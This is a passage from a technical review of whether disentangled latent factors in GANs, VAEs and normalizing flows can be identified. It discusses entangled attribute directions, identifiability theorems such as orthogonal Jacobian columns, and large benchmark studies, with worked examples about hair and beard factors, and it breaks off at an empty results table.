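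Earrings caught out Balakrishnan and colleagues in 2020. They had people rate every generated face for seven attributes, and then fitted a regression that related the classifiers' errors to all of them at once. Only after collecting the ratings did they notice that turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. They give three conditions for reading a regression coefficient as the effect of an attribute:

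1. The relationship is roughly linear.
2. The regression includes every relevant attribute.
3. The regression leaves out any attribute that the one of interest itself influences.

An experimenter, they add, can never be completely sure of having met them.

Some joint changes are legitimate, as the third condition implies. Ageing turns hair grey, so a direction that adds both wrinkles and grey hair may represent ageing accurately. Whether the effect of grey hair counts as part of the effect of age depends on the question and on what is assumed to cause what. Bjøru and colleagues state these assumptions in a causal model of the concepts, and stress that the choice of model also affects what an explanation covers.

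### Do labels solve the problem?

The theorem does not apply to methods that use attribute labels to choose directions. Labels help, but directions chosen with them can still be entangled.

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, used a trained predictor to label 500,000 generated faces and found one direction for each of five attributes. The cosine between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. The cosine was 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 for gender and eyeglasses. Making a face older therefore also tended to make it more male.

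*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) explains how this happens. If attributes are correlated in the generated faces, the groups with and without an attribute also differ in other ways. Suppose that 70% of the faces with glasses are old, but only 30% of those without. The direction between the two groups' average codes will then include roughly 40% of the difference between old and young. The paper proposes balancing the groups, but this is possible only for labelled attributes and, as Denton and colleagues found, may not be enough.

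Another remedy is to subtract the overlap between directions. Shen and colleagues removed the part of the age direction that pointed along the gender direction, and could then age a face without making it more male. This failed in one of StyleGAN's intermediate spaces, where the age direction added glasses even though it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee separate changes in the picture. Balakrishnan and colleagues made each direction perpendicular to those they had found for the other attributes, including facial hair, but lengthening men's hair still added beards.

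Labels can also be used to train the generator itself. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties that a coordinate for a factor such as hue might have. The coordinate is consistent if the hue stays the same whenever the coordinate does, and restricted if moving it changes only the hue, which is the control that explanations need. They proved that if the generator matches the labelled data perfectly, labels for one factor guarantee that its coordinate is consistent but not that it is restricted.

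Their counterexample uses an angle and a point in a disc, which we can picture as an object's hue (its angle on a colour wheel) and its position on a round table. In an entangled generator, turning the hue by some angle also moves the object around the table by the same angle. If objects are equally likely to be anywhere on the table, this movement leaves the distribution of pictures and hue labels unchanged, so we can't detect it from the labels. But a classifier that responded only to position would appear to respond to hue.

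Labelling every factor closes this gap, because if each factor depends only on its own coordinate, no coordinate can affect a second factor. Shu and colleagues also found in 2019 that the two properties were strongly correlated across 864 models trained on simple rendered scenes, even though each model was trained for only one of them. They could not explain the correlation, and they found exceptions among other researchers' models, but it suggests that labelling one factor may often work better than the theory guarantees.

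Newer generators with built-in labels still change attributes together. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model with a layer of labelled concepts that a user can switch on or off. Switching the "male" concept on also removes makeup, and the model tends to suppress rare combinations such as a beard on a female face. Oueslati and colleagues present keeping these correlations as an advantage, and it does help keep the pictures plausible. But it also makes it hard to find out how a classifier would treat a bearded woman or a man wearing makeup.

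## Assumptions under which the factors can be recovered

Since *G* and *G*′ make the same portraits, a theorem that restores identifiability has to assume something that *G* satisfies and *G*′ doesn't. The assumption may concern how the factors vary, what information comes with the images, or how the generator turns factors into images. Such an assumption is usually hard to check because it describes the actual process that produced the images.

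Under these theorems, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. For nonlinear generators, the rescaling can include uneven stretching, because the images alone don't determine whether a recovered factor is hair length or its percentile.

### Linear mixing

If each unit of hair length adds one fixed pattern to the picture and each unit of beard adds another, the generator is linear. The result for weighted sums of voices then applies, so the pictures determine independent factors if at most one factor follows a bell curve.

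For example, the values of two uniform factors fill a square, and multiplying by *A* tilts it. The first new coordinate reaches its maximum at a corner, where the second can take only one value. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, so the independence assumption excludes this mixture.

A user can test linearity by averaging two pictures. If pictures depend linearly on their factors, the result should be a picture with the average of those factors. Averaging a long-haired portrait and a short-haired one gives a double exposure rather than a portrait with medium-length hair, so the theorem that assumes linearity doesn't apply to photographs.

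### A side variable

Nonlinear generators become identifiable if each image comes with a suitable side variable *u*, such as the time or a class label. The factors must be independent among images with the same *u*:

p(*z* | *u*) = p(z₁ | *u*) · p(z₂ | *u*) · … · p(z_d | *u*).

In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved that this is enough if *u* changes the factors' distributions in sufficiently varied ways. Their method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of an observation and its *u* from pairs in which *u* has been shuffled. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues applied the idea to VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), replacing the shuffling task with approximate maximum likelihood.

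The side variable helps because a mixture must now preserve the factors' distribution for every value of *u*. Suppose the portraits come from two decades. In the first, hair and beard both follow a standard bell curve, so their values form a round cloud that *A* leaves unchanged. In the second, hair length has twice the spread, so the cloud is an oval. Multiplying by *A* tilts the oval and gives the new coordinates a correlation of −0.58, so they are no longer independent within that decade. If both spreads had doubled, the cloud would have stayed round and the dates would not have helped.

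A user can check whether the recovered coordinates vary differently between decades. Independence within a decade is a more doubtful assumption. The sitter's age probably affects both hair and beard, and knowing the decade doesn't remove that link. If a test shows that the recovered coordinates are dependent within a decade, something has gone wrong, but passing the test doesn't prove that the true factors were independent.

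### Pairs that share some factors

In 2020 Locatello, Poole and colleagues proved that the factors can be recovered from pairs of images in which the second image keeps some factors of the first and resamples the others. The method requires the number of changed factors but not their identities, and the set of changed factors must vary enough across pairs to single out each factor.

When a pair differs only in the beard, by one unit, the code for *G* changes by (0, 1), so one coordinate stays fixed, as the assumption requires. The code for *G*′ changes by (−0.6, −0.8), so no coordinate stays fixed, and a learner that requires a fixed coordinate will reject *G*′.

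Someone who makes the pairs, for example with a graphics program, can easily guarantee that this assumption holds. It is less safe for two photographs of the same person, because the lighting or expression may also have changed. Two factors that always change together still cannot be separated.

### Limits on the generator

The remaining theorems use unlabelled, unpaired images and restrict the generator instead. Some restrictions are too weak to recover the factors. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proved in 2022 that a volume-preserving generator, which never expands or compresses a region of the latent space, can still mix them.

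The same paper proved that conformal generators are identifiable. A generator is conformal if it preserves angles, so that two small perpendicular changes to the code make perpendicular changes to the picture, whatever their directions. The pictures then determine the factors if there are three or more independent factors and at most one follows a bell curve. In three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps from codes to codes are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and inversion in a sphere. Two conformal generators of the same pictures can differ only by such a map, and independence excludes the maps that mix the factors. The result for two factors also requires the factors to have bounded ranges.

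Conformality also requires every factor to have the same strength at any given code. A unit of earring size would have to change the picture as much as a unit of hair length. Rescaling each factor separately relaxes this a little, but the same rescaling must make the strengths equal at every code in the latent space.

### Orthogonal columns

Independent mechanism analysis, which Gresele and colleagues proposed in 2021, drops the requirement of equal strength. It assumes that any two columns of the generator's Jacobian are orthogonal at every code, meaning that their inner product is zero. Each column lists how much every pixel changes when one factor increases slightly.

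The idea comes from research on causality. When several people speak in a room, nobody fine-tunes one speaker's position to another's, so each position should affect the recordings in its own way. Gresele and colleagues add the geometric argument that two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

A linear generator shows what the assumption excludes. Let *G* have orthogonal columns *c*₁ for hair and *c*₂ for beard, with lengths *a* and *b*. The columns of *G*′ are then

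0.8*c*₁ − 0.6*c*₂ and −0.6*c*₁ − 0.8*c*₂,

and their inner product is −0.48*a*² + 0.48*b*² = 0.48(*b*² − *a*²). Orthogonality therefore excludes *G*′ unless hair and beard change the picture equally strongly. If *a* = *b*, both generators have orthogonal columns, and only the distribution of the factors can separate them. Uniform factors would do so, but bell-curve factors would not.

Gresele and colleagues measure how far a generator is from orthogonality with *C*_IMA. At each code, they take the logarithm of the product of the column lengths and subtract the logarithm of the volume that the columns span, then average the results over codes. *C*_IMA is zero if the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For *G*′ with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, it is 0.21. With *a* = 1.05 and *b* = 1, it is 0.001, and the columns meet at about 93 degrees. Such a small value would be hard to distinguish from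 zero in a trained network, so factors of similar strength may be inseparable in practice even where the theorem shows that they can be separated.

Gresele and colleagues proved that *C*_IMA is positive for Darmois's construction whenever the observed variables are dependent. If the generator is conformal and at least one factor is not Gaussian, it is also positive after nearly every rotated-Gaussian map. In their 2021 experiments, adding *C*_IMA as a training penalty improved recovery in tests with five and seven factors. These results cover the best-known mixed solutions but not all of them, and they assume as many observed variables as factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to observations with more dimensions than factors, such as images, and found that it still avoids several kinds of mixture.

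Requiring independent factors and orthogonal Jacobian columns does not rule out every mixture. For example, a point in a solid ball can be described by its longitude, its distance from the centre, and its height above the equatorial plane divided by that distance. If the points are distributed the same way in every direction from the centre, these three factors are independent. Their columns are also orthogonal, because they point east, outwards and north. Moving the north pole gives a new longitude and relative height that mix the old ones, but the factors are still independent and their columns are still orthogonal. The example does not require any of the factors to be Gaussian.

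*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, which proves a general version of this counterexample, describes it as exceptional. The counterexample needs a perfectly round distribution of observations, and its coordinates break down at the poles, where every longitude gives the same point. The paper conjectures that typical orthogonal generators are identifiable, but it proves only that if an orthogonal generator stays fixed near the edges of the latent space, one cannot gradually deform it into a different orthogonal generator of the same data. There could still be a mixed solution that no gradual deformation reaches. In October 2025, *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* still described the work on orthogonal columns as lacking a comprehensive account of identifiability.

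### A general theorem for orthogonal generators

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, supply a general theorem. It does not need independent factors, and it assumes three things in place of independence:

1. The columns of the Jacobian are orthogonal at every code.
2. Varying several factors together brings nothing new. If one knows how the columns' directions change as each factor varies alone, to all orders of derivative, that determines how they change when several factors vary at once.
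3. Each factor has a bounded range, and every combination of values can occur, although some may be rare.

Under these conditions the images determine the factors. The proof takes two generators that satisfy the conditions and make the same images, and examines the map from one generator's codes to the other's.

Because both sets of columns are orthogonal, the Jacobian of this map stretches each coordinate separately, applies a rotation or reflection *R*, and then stretches each coordinate separately again. Once each factor is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the codes fill a cube, and the map must send each face to a face. On a face, *R* therefore cannot mix the factor at its limit with the others. Along an edge, all factors but one are at their limits, so *R* can only reorder the factors or reverse their directions.

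So *R* stays constant along every edge that meets at a corner, and the condition on joint variation makes it constant there in all other directions. The paper also assumes that the generators are analytic, so their behaviour near one point determines their behaviour everywhere. *R* is therefore constant throughout the cube, and the map only reorders and rescales the factors.

For uniform factors, the map *f* from the impossibility theorem sends the whole edge of the cube where hair length is at its maximum to a single corner. *G*′ therefore makes the same picture from every code along one of its edges, so requiring invertibility on the edges is enough to exclude it. Other mixtures change only the interior of the cube, and to exclude these, the proof needs orthogonality and the joint-variation condition.

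That condition is the hardest of the three to assess. Suppose that *R* turns the coordinates by an angle equal to z₁z₂. The angle is zero along both edges that meet at the corner (0, 0), but not inside the square. The condition assumes that such twists do not occur, although one might have hoped to derive this from orthogonality. Simon and colleagues defend it by arguing that an effect that belongs to several factors jointly but to none individually would be "a mechanism with no owner". Real images may contain such effects. For example, the shape of a nose's shadow depends jointly on the angle of the head and the position of the lamp. The condition is also difficult to check because it is stated for a pair of generators, one of which is unknown.

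For independent factors, Simon and colleagues give a version that doesn't need bounded ranges but allows at most one factor to be normally distributed. The example with the movable north pole would contradict this result if the proof did not require the map between codes to stay smooth and invertible up to the edges of the cube, a condition that fails at the poles. The proposition does not state this requirement, so its guarantee looks broader than it is.

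### The ball on a field

Simon and colleagues illustrate the third condition with the position of a ball on a field. One can describe it by Cartesian coordinates (*x*, *y*) or by polar coordinates, a distance and an angle from a fixed point. Both descriptions have orthogonal columns. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, *x* and *y* are independent, which favours the Cartesian description.

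Without assuming independence, orthogonality alone gives no reason to prefer Cartesian or polar coordinates for the ball's position. But on a rectangular field every *x* can occur with every *y*, whereas the greatest possible distance from the origin depends on the angle, because the corners are further away than the sides. Requiring all combinations to occur therefore selects the Cartesian coordinates, even if the ball spends most of its time near one goal.

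The recovered coordinates depend on the shape of the field. On a field shaped like the bend of a running track, every distance from the centre of the bend can occur with every angle, so the same theorem yields polar coordinates. These may be the natural description of such a field, but they follow from the boundary of the data, not from what anyone means by position.

Correlation between factors doesn't prevent recovery as long as every combination of their values is possible. Simon and colleagues give the example of altitude and temperature, which are correlated even though a heated room on a mountain is both high and warm. Age and beard thickness fail the condition in photographs of people of all ages, because no young child has a full beard. If the factors have labels, a user can look for missing combinations. Without labels, missing combinations are difficult to detect, and a finite collection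 doesn't show whether one is impossible or only rare.

### Experiments with normalizing flows

Simon and colleagues tested the theorem with normalizing flows, generators built entirely from invertible steps, which allow the exact probability density of each observation to be calculated. They created artificial data from three, six or nine factors, some independent and some strongly dependent. They drew some of the dependent codes, typically a quarter, uniformly from the whole cube so that all combinations would occur. They passed the codes through known functions with orthogonal columns, half of them conformal and half more general.

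They trained 720 flows in all, half of them with *C*_IMA as a penalty. The flows fitted the data about equally well with and without the penalty, but only those trained with it recovered the factors reliably. The table gives average results for six independent factors. The correlation is between each true factor and its matched coordinate, and the other two columns are DCI scores.

| | Correlation | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
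|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without the penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Flow with the penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The ordinary flows kept almost all the information about the factors but mixed it across coordinates, as the impossibility theorem leads one to expect. VAEs, whose training partly favours orthogonal columns, had an intermediate disentanglement score of 0.48. Results were similar for dependent and independent factors.

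These experiments support the theorem on data built to satisfy its assumptions, though training sometimes failed even then. Recovery got worse with nine factors because some flows folded the latent space over on itself. Simon and colleagues added another penalty to keep points near the boundary in place, and acknowledge that this requires some prior knowledge of the data's domain. None of the observations were images. The original penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images, and they describe finding an efficient substitute as an open problem.

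### Does this contradict the impossibility theorem?

Simon and colleagues write that their findings "challenge the prevailing impossibility claims for unsupervised disentanglement", but the two results are mathematically compatible. The 2019 theorem puts no limit on the generator, and nothing in the 2026 paper shows that *G*′ doesn't exist or that it makes different portraits. The 2026 theorem applies only to generators that meet its conditions, and *G*′ doesn't meet them.

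Orthogonality is the kind of two-sided inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues called for, because the true generator must have it and the learner must enforce it. The 2026 result does count against the looser claim that unlabelled images can never justify confidence in the recovered factors. It also shows that the factors need not be independent, although much of the earlier work assumed they were.

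Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that real factors may not be orthogonal. They treat orthogonality as a criterion for what should count as a concept, rather than a property to verify in each data set. Such a criterion can't be false, but it may pick out the wrong concepts. If someone explaining a classifier wants to know about hair length, the theorem guarantees that factor's recovery only if it meets the criterion.

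### Factors that change different pixels

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by how they act on the image. They prove identifiability under any one of several conditions, none of which restricts the dependence between factors. The proofs do require that each factor can vary freely around every possible code. A factor may have several dimensions, such as the position and colour of one object, in which case the results guarantee that the objects separate from each other but not that position separates from colour.

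| Type | Condition on the factors | Images that can break it |
|---|---|---|
| D | No two factors change the same pixel | Shadows, reflections, partial occlusion |
| M | Each factor changes some pixel that any given other factor does not | An object visible only in a reflection |
| S | Any mixing of the factors increases the total number of pixel changes | Factors that share more than half their pixels |
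| H₂ | The image is a sum of separate parts, one for each factor | Partial occlusion, and usually shadows and reflections |

Each theorem also requires that no factor can be split into smaller factors of the same type, and types M and H₂ need further technical conditions.

Type S is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose that hair changes 100 pixels and beard changes 60, with 20 in common. The two columns then have 160 non-zero entries in total. One could try to reduce this total by subtracting a multiple of the beard column from the hair column. Even if the two cancelled perfectly in all 20 shared pixels, the new hair column would have 80 + 40 = 120 non-zero entries, and the total would rise to 180. If they shared 40 pixels instead, perfect cancellation would reduce the total to 140, and the true factors would no longer be the sparsest choice.

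Unlike orthogonality, this rule works when the factors have equal strength, because it counts the changed pixels and ignores the size of each change. Matthes and colleagues point out that orthogonality determines the factors only up to a linear mixture without an assumption about their distribution, even for generators that preserve all small distances. This agrees with the theorem of Simon and colleagues, which requires that all combinations of factors occur.

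Counting non-zero entries is impractical during training, so Matthes and colleagues tried a smoother penalty on factors that affect the same outputs. The penalty worked on synthetic data when the overlap was small, but training reached a poor solution more often when the overlap was larger.

### Testing the assumptions on real factors

Conditions about separate pixels suit scenes made of separate objects. Facial attributes are harder because many of them alter the same pixels. Age and wrinkles are an extreme case. Ageing adds wrinkles and turns hair grey, so it changes every pixel that wrinkles change, and others too. This overlap violates types D and M and is too large for the simple rule that guarantees type S.

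Orthogonality fails as well. If *w* is the change that wrinkles make to the picture and *h* is the change that greying hair makes, then *w* and *h* are orthogonal because they affect different pixels. The column for wrinkles is *w*, but the column for age is *w* + *h*, and the inner product of these columns is the squared length of *w*. If *h* is twice as long as *w*, the columns meet at 63 degrees instead of 90. A method that requires orthogonal columns could return wrinkles and grey hair as two factors, but not wrinkles and age. Wrinkles and grey hair might still be a good basis for an explanation, as long as nobody labels either direction "age".

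Orthogonality also fails for lighting and skin tone, which are separate factors by any ordinary standard, whereas age and wrinkles arguably are not, since age causes wrinkles. Brighter light raises every pixel in proportion to its value, and a lighter skin tone does roughly the same to the skin alone. If the skin accounts for 36% of the sum of squared pixel values, the cosine between the two columns is 0.6, but orthogonality requires it to be 0.

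Horizontal and vertical position are clearly distinct factors, but whether their columns are orthogonal depends on the shape of the object. For a round ball, small movements to the right and upwards make orthogonal changes to the picture. For a long stick that slopes up to the right, the two movements make nearly opposite changes, because moving right uncovers the strip of background that moving up would cover.

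Two factors that change the same pixels can still be orthogonal, because positive and negative terms in the inner product can cancel. For example, fine lines on a cheek that lighten as many pixels as they darken are nearly orthogonal to a smooth change in brightness across it. Orthogonality also depends on how the picture is encoded. Doubling the values in the blue channel changes the inner products even though the faces stay the same. A user can compute the columns and check the angles between them for a graphics program, but doing this for photographs would require already knowing the true factors.

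## Experiments that trained models on data with known factors

Measuring how often training reaches a disentangled solution despite the impossibility theorem requires images whose true factors are known. Locatello and colleagues used four datasets of such images in their 2019 study: dSprites (flat white shapes), Shapes3D (simple rendered rooms), Cars3D (cars) and SmallNORB (toys). They added three versions of dSprites, one with random colours, one with a noisy background, and one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

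Images in datasets with known factors are much simpler than photographs. Locatello and colleagues note that most are synthetic, and that each dataset has only a few factors, which are independent and take discrete values with equal frequency. It is hard to blame a method's failure on such simple data, but a method that works here might still fail on portraits, where many factors vary together and most are unrecorded.

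### The 12,000-model study

The study compared six methods. All are VAEs with an extra or heavier penalty in training.

| Method | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| β-VAE | Codes that stray from the bell curve, with a weight β that can exceed the usual 1 |
| AnnealedVAE | Any gap between the usual bell-curve penalty and a target that rises during training |
| FactorVAE | Statistical dependence between coordinates, estimated with a discriminator network |
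| β-TCVAE | The same dependence, estimated with a formula from each batch of images |
| DIP-VAE-I | Correlation between coordinates of the average code for each image, and variances other than 1 |
| DIP-VAE-II | The same for codes drawn at random from the encoder's clouds |

Locatello and colleagues tested six methods on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds at each strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seed determines chance events in training, such as the network's starting weights. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates, so the study provides little evidence about other architectures.

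The penalties mostly worked as intended on codes sampled from the encoder's distribution for each image, and the coordinates of these codes were nearly uncorrelated. But researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the image's code, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty made the coordinates of the mean *more* correlated. Noise can hide such a correlation. Suppose that the means of two coordinates have a correlation of 1 and each has a variance of 0.01, and that the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.99 to each. The sampled coordinates then have a correlation of only 0.01.

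### Method, strength and luck

No method was consistently the best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, averaged over the data sets and six different scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed often scored higher than a run with an unlucky one, even when its regularization strength was a worse choice.

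The averages hide large differences. For the DCI disentanglement score, the percentages were as follows.

| Data set | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71 | 89 | 11 |
| Color-dSprites | 39 | 80 | 20 |
| Shapes3D | 21 | 78 | 22 |
| dSprites | 41 | 77 | 23 |
| Scream-dSprites | 50 | 74 | 26 |
| Cars3D | 36 | 69 | 31 |
| Noisy-dSprites | 21 | 42 | 58 |

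On this score the seed accounts for about 27% of the variance on average, rather less than the headline 41%. The split also depends on the strengths tried, and a wider range would have given strength a larger share. So I would not expect the headline figure to hold in general, but even if the seed accounted for only a fifth of the variance, that would be a problem for anyone who trains one model and then uses it to explain a classifier.

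### Choosing a model without labels

Training 50 models and keeping the best would reduce the role of luck, but choosing the best by disentanglement score requires factor labels. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested quantities that can be computed without labels: the reconstruction error, the bell-curve penalty, the overall training objective and the dependence between coordinates. Some of these correlated with disentanglement on some data sets, but none did so consistently enough to identify the good runs.

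They also tested whether settings chosen on labelled data carry over. In each of 10,000 trials, they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random and found the method and strength that scored highest for that combination. They then compared an already trained model with those settings and a different seed to a model drawn at random. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model with the chosen settings did at least as well as the random one.

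| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7 | 59.3 |
| Different score | 62.6 | 54.9 |

Random choice would give about 50%, or slightly more because ties count as successes. The 80.7% is therefore a real advantage, but it requires labels for the data set one wants to use. The right-hand column applies to someone who tunes a method on dSprites and then uses it on unlabelled images.

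*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* extended the study in 2020 to more than 14,000 models and an eighth data set, MPI3D, which contains real images of a robotic arm. The percentages hardly changed. They were 81.9 and 59.6 in the top row, and 62.1 and 52.7 in the bottom row.

The drop from the top row to the bottom occurs partly because the scores measure different things. The 2020 paper shows two models trained on Shapes3D that look about equally disentangled when one changes their coordinates. The first has the higher mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33) but the lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 against 0.94). The mutual information gap falls when one factor is spread over two coordinates, whereas the DCI disentanglement score falls when one coordinate captures two factors.

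In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention a 2019 proposal by Duan and colleagues to select models by their stability. This may help to find settings at which training is predictable. But the results of different runs can agree and all be wrong if something in the training pushes every run towards the same mixture of factors, as it does in VAEs.

### Why VAEs line up with the factors at all

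Some of these models scored well, which is surprising given the theorem. The factors often lie close to the coordinate axes of a VAE's latent space. One would expect them to lie along arbitrary directions, because the bell-curve distribution of the VAE's codes looks the same after any rotation.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the encoder. The encoder maps each image to a cloud of possible codes, and during training the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random from that cloud. The standard encoder gives every coordinate its own amount of noise but doesn't let the noise in two coordinates be correlated. The cloud's covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, which means the cloud can stretch along the coordinate axes but can't tilt. Rolínek and colleagues assume that people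 adopted this restriction to simplify computation, hence the "by Accident" in the title.

If the clouds could tilt, rotating all the codes and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the training loss unchanged. With upright clouds, the rotated model generally has a higher loss, and comparing the portrait generators *G* and *G*′ shows how much higher.

Let the decoder be linear. One unit of hair adds a pattern of length 2 to the picture, and one unit of beard adds a perpendicular pattern of length 1. Write s₁ and s₂ for the variances of the noise in the two coordinates, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the lengths of the patterns that the coordinates add. The noise then contributes an average squared error of

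s₁ℓ₁² + s₂ℓ₂².

Less noise would reduce this error but increase the bell-curve penalty. When the noise is small, as Rolínek and colleagues found it usually is for coordinates that the decoder uses, the noise's contribution to the penalty depends almost entirely on the product s₁s₂. If we hold that product fixed at *q*², we minimize the error by putting more noise where it adds less error, until both coordinates contribute equally. The total error is then 2*q*ℓ₁ℓ₂.

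For *G* the lengths are 2 and 1, and the error is 4*q*. For *G*′ the squared lengths are 0.64 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 2.92 and 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 2.08, and the error is 4.93*q*. The two models make the same portraits, but noise causes 23% more error in *G*′, so training moves away from it.

The logarithm of 4.93/4 is 0.21, which is also the value of *C*_IMA for this pair of strengths. The values match because turning the codes doesn't change the area that the two patterns span, so the product of the patterns' lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular. Upright noise thus gives a VAE roughly the penalty that Gresele and colleagues later added deliberately.

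For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues proved a local version. They held the rest of the model fixed and optimised only the noise levels and the rotation of the codes around each image. At every optimum, the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal, and there are no inferior local optima. Real training adjusts network weights rather than rotations, and the proof doesn't cover the local optima where those weights can get stuck.

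Their 2018 experiments on dSprites compared encoders with and without the restriction. The disentanglement score is a variant of the mutual information gap. The other score measures how far the decoder's columns are from orthogonal, with 0 as the ideal.

| Model | Disentanglement | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE whose clouds can tilt | 0.12 | 1.73 |
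| Plain autoencoder, no noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Decoder with random weights | – | 1.86 |

Letting the clouds tilt removed most of the β-VAE's advantage over a plain autoencoder. But 0.33 is still a low score, so the push towards the axes exists but is too weak to align the model with them fully. When Rolínek and colleagues restarted the same β-VAE many times, the runs that came closer to orthogonality also had higher disentanglement scores. Some of the variation that the larger study attributed to the random seed may therefore reflect how close each run came to orthogonality.

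*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) later tightened the argument by working from the encoder's side. As Simon and colleagues summarise the result, axis-aligned Gaussian posteriors make the rows of the encoder's Jacobian orthogonal, and when the noise is small the decoder nearly inverts the encoder, which makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian orthogonal.

Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, replaced the approximations with an exact formula for the best Gaussian cloud. If Σ is its covariance, *J* the decoder's Jacobian and σ² the variance of the pixel noise that the VAE assumes, then

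Σ⁻¹ = *I* + (1/βσ²) · E[*J*ᵀ*J* − *K*],

where E is an average over the codes in the cloud and *K* combines the curvature of the decoder with the reconstruction error. The off-diagonal entries of *J*ᵀ*J* are the inner products between columns. A decoder for which the right-hand side is diagonal loses nothing when the encoder may only use upright clouds, and any other decoder loses something.

The formula also shows how the push can fail. It constrains only the average over a cloud, so columns could be skewed one way at some codes and the other way at others. It constrains only the difference between two terms, so *J*ᵀ*J* can have nonzero off-diagonal entries if *K* offsets them. And it applies only where the encoder places its clouds. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. A larger β widens the clouds and so spreads the push over more of the latent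 space, which would explain why β-VAEs do better. It also makes the pictures blurrier.

### When the preferred axes are the wrong ones

None of this involves hair, beards or any other factor that people care about. Axis-aligned noise favours certain axes, which match those factors only if the data happen to be structured that way.

The clearest result is for linear decoders. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a simplified linear VAE performs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. So a linear VAE recovers hair and beard if they are the principal components of the portraits. This requires three conditions, any of which can fail.

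First, the factors need different strengths, for the same reason that orthogonal columns alone can't separate equally strong factors. With strengths of 1.05 and 1, the error of *G*′ is only 0.1% higher. Other differences between training runs can easily hide an advantage that small, which may be one reason the training loss predicted disentanglement so poorly in the 12,000-model study.

The second requirement is that the patterns be perpendicular. Zietlow and colleagues investigated this by slightly changing every image in dSprites and Shapes3D so that the same factors still generated the images, but the local directions of greatest variance no longer matched those factors. The leading VAE methods stopped producing disentangled codes. A non-VAE method that uses the order of images in a sequence did as well as before, so the factors could still be found.

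A small change to the pictures can turn the axes that a linear VAE learns. Suppose hair and beard have strengths 1.05 and 1, and every portrait gains a faint extra texture whose intensity is 0.3 × (hair + beard). The texture supplies about 8% of the total variance in the pictures. Each portrait still has one hair length and one beard thickness, but the learned axes turn by 30 degrees. One step along the first axis now lengthens the hair by 0.86 and thickens the beard by 0.50.

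High scores on dSprites could mean that VAEs detect the factors of a scene, or that the makers of dSprites chose factors that align with the variance. I find this experiment the most telling of the group because it separates these two explanations, which the benchmark scores alone can't do. The second seems to account for the scores, at least in large part.

The third requirement is that the factors be uncorrelated, which all seven data sets of the 2019 study guarantee and portraits don't. Go back to strengths of 2 and 1 with perpendicular patterns, so that the first two requirements hold, and suppose that long hair tends to go with thin beards, with a correlation of −0.5. The principal components of the portraits are now mixtures, and a linear VAE that fits the data has these coordinates:

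| | Change in hair | Change in beard |
|---|---|---|
| One step along the first coordinate | +0.99 | −0.60 |
| One step along the second coordinate | +0.12 | +0.80 |

Anyone looking at the pictures would call the first coordinate "longer hair". A classifier with the score 2z₂ uses only the beard, but a step along this coordinate lowers its score by 1.2, so a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier penalises long hair.

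This happens because the VAE's fixed Gaussian distribution can't represent correlated factors, so the model has to find uncorrelated coordinates and build the correlation into the decoder. The flows that Simon and colleagues trained on correlated factors could avoid this because they also learned the distribution of the codes. These exact figures don't apply to a nonlinear VAE, which responds more to local variance than to overall variance. Simon and colleagues still expect nonlinear VAEs to have problems with correlated factors, and they list dependence between factors among the settings in which VAEs fail.

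### Experiments from 2026

Simon and colleagues tested the noise explanation again in 2026, using the benchmark code from the 2019 study and ten seeds per model. They replaced the axis-aligned Gaussians in a β-VAE's encoder with distributions of almost any shape, produced by a normalizing flow, and kept the rest of the architecture and the training procedure the same. If independence between coordinates were what mattered, the more flexible encoder should have helped, because it can match the Gaussian prior more closely.

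It did the opposite. These are the DCI disentanglement scores, with the standard deviation over seeds.

| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|
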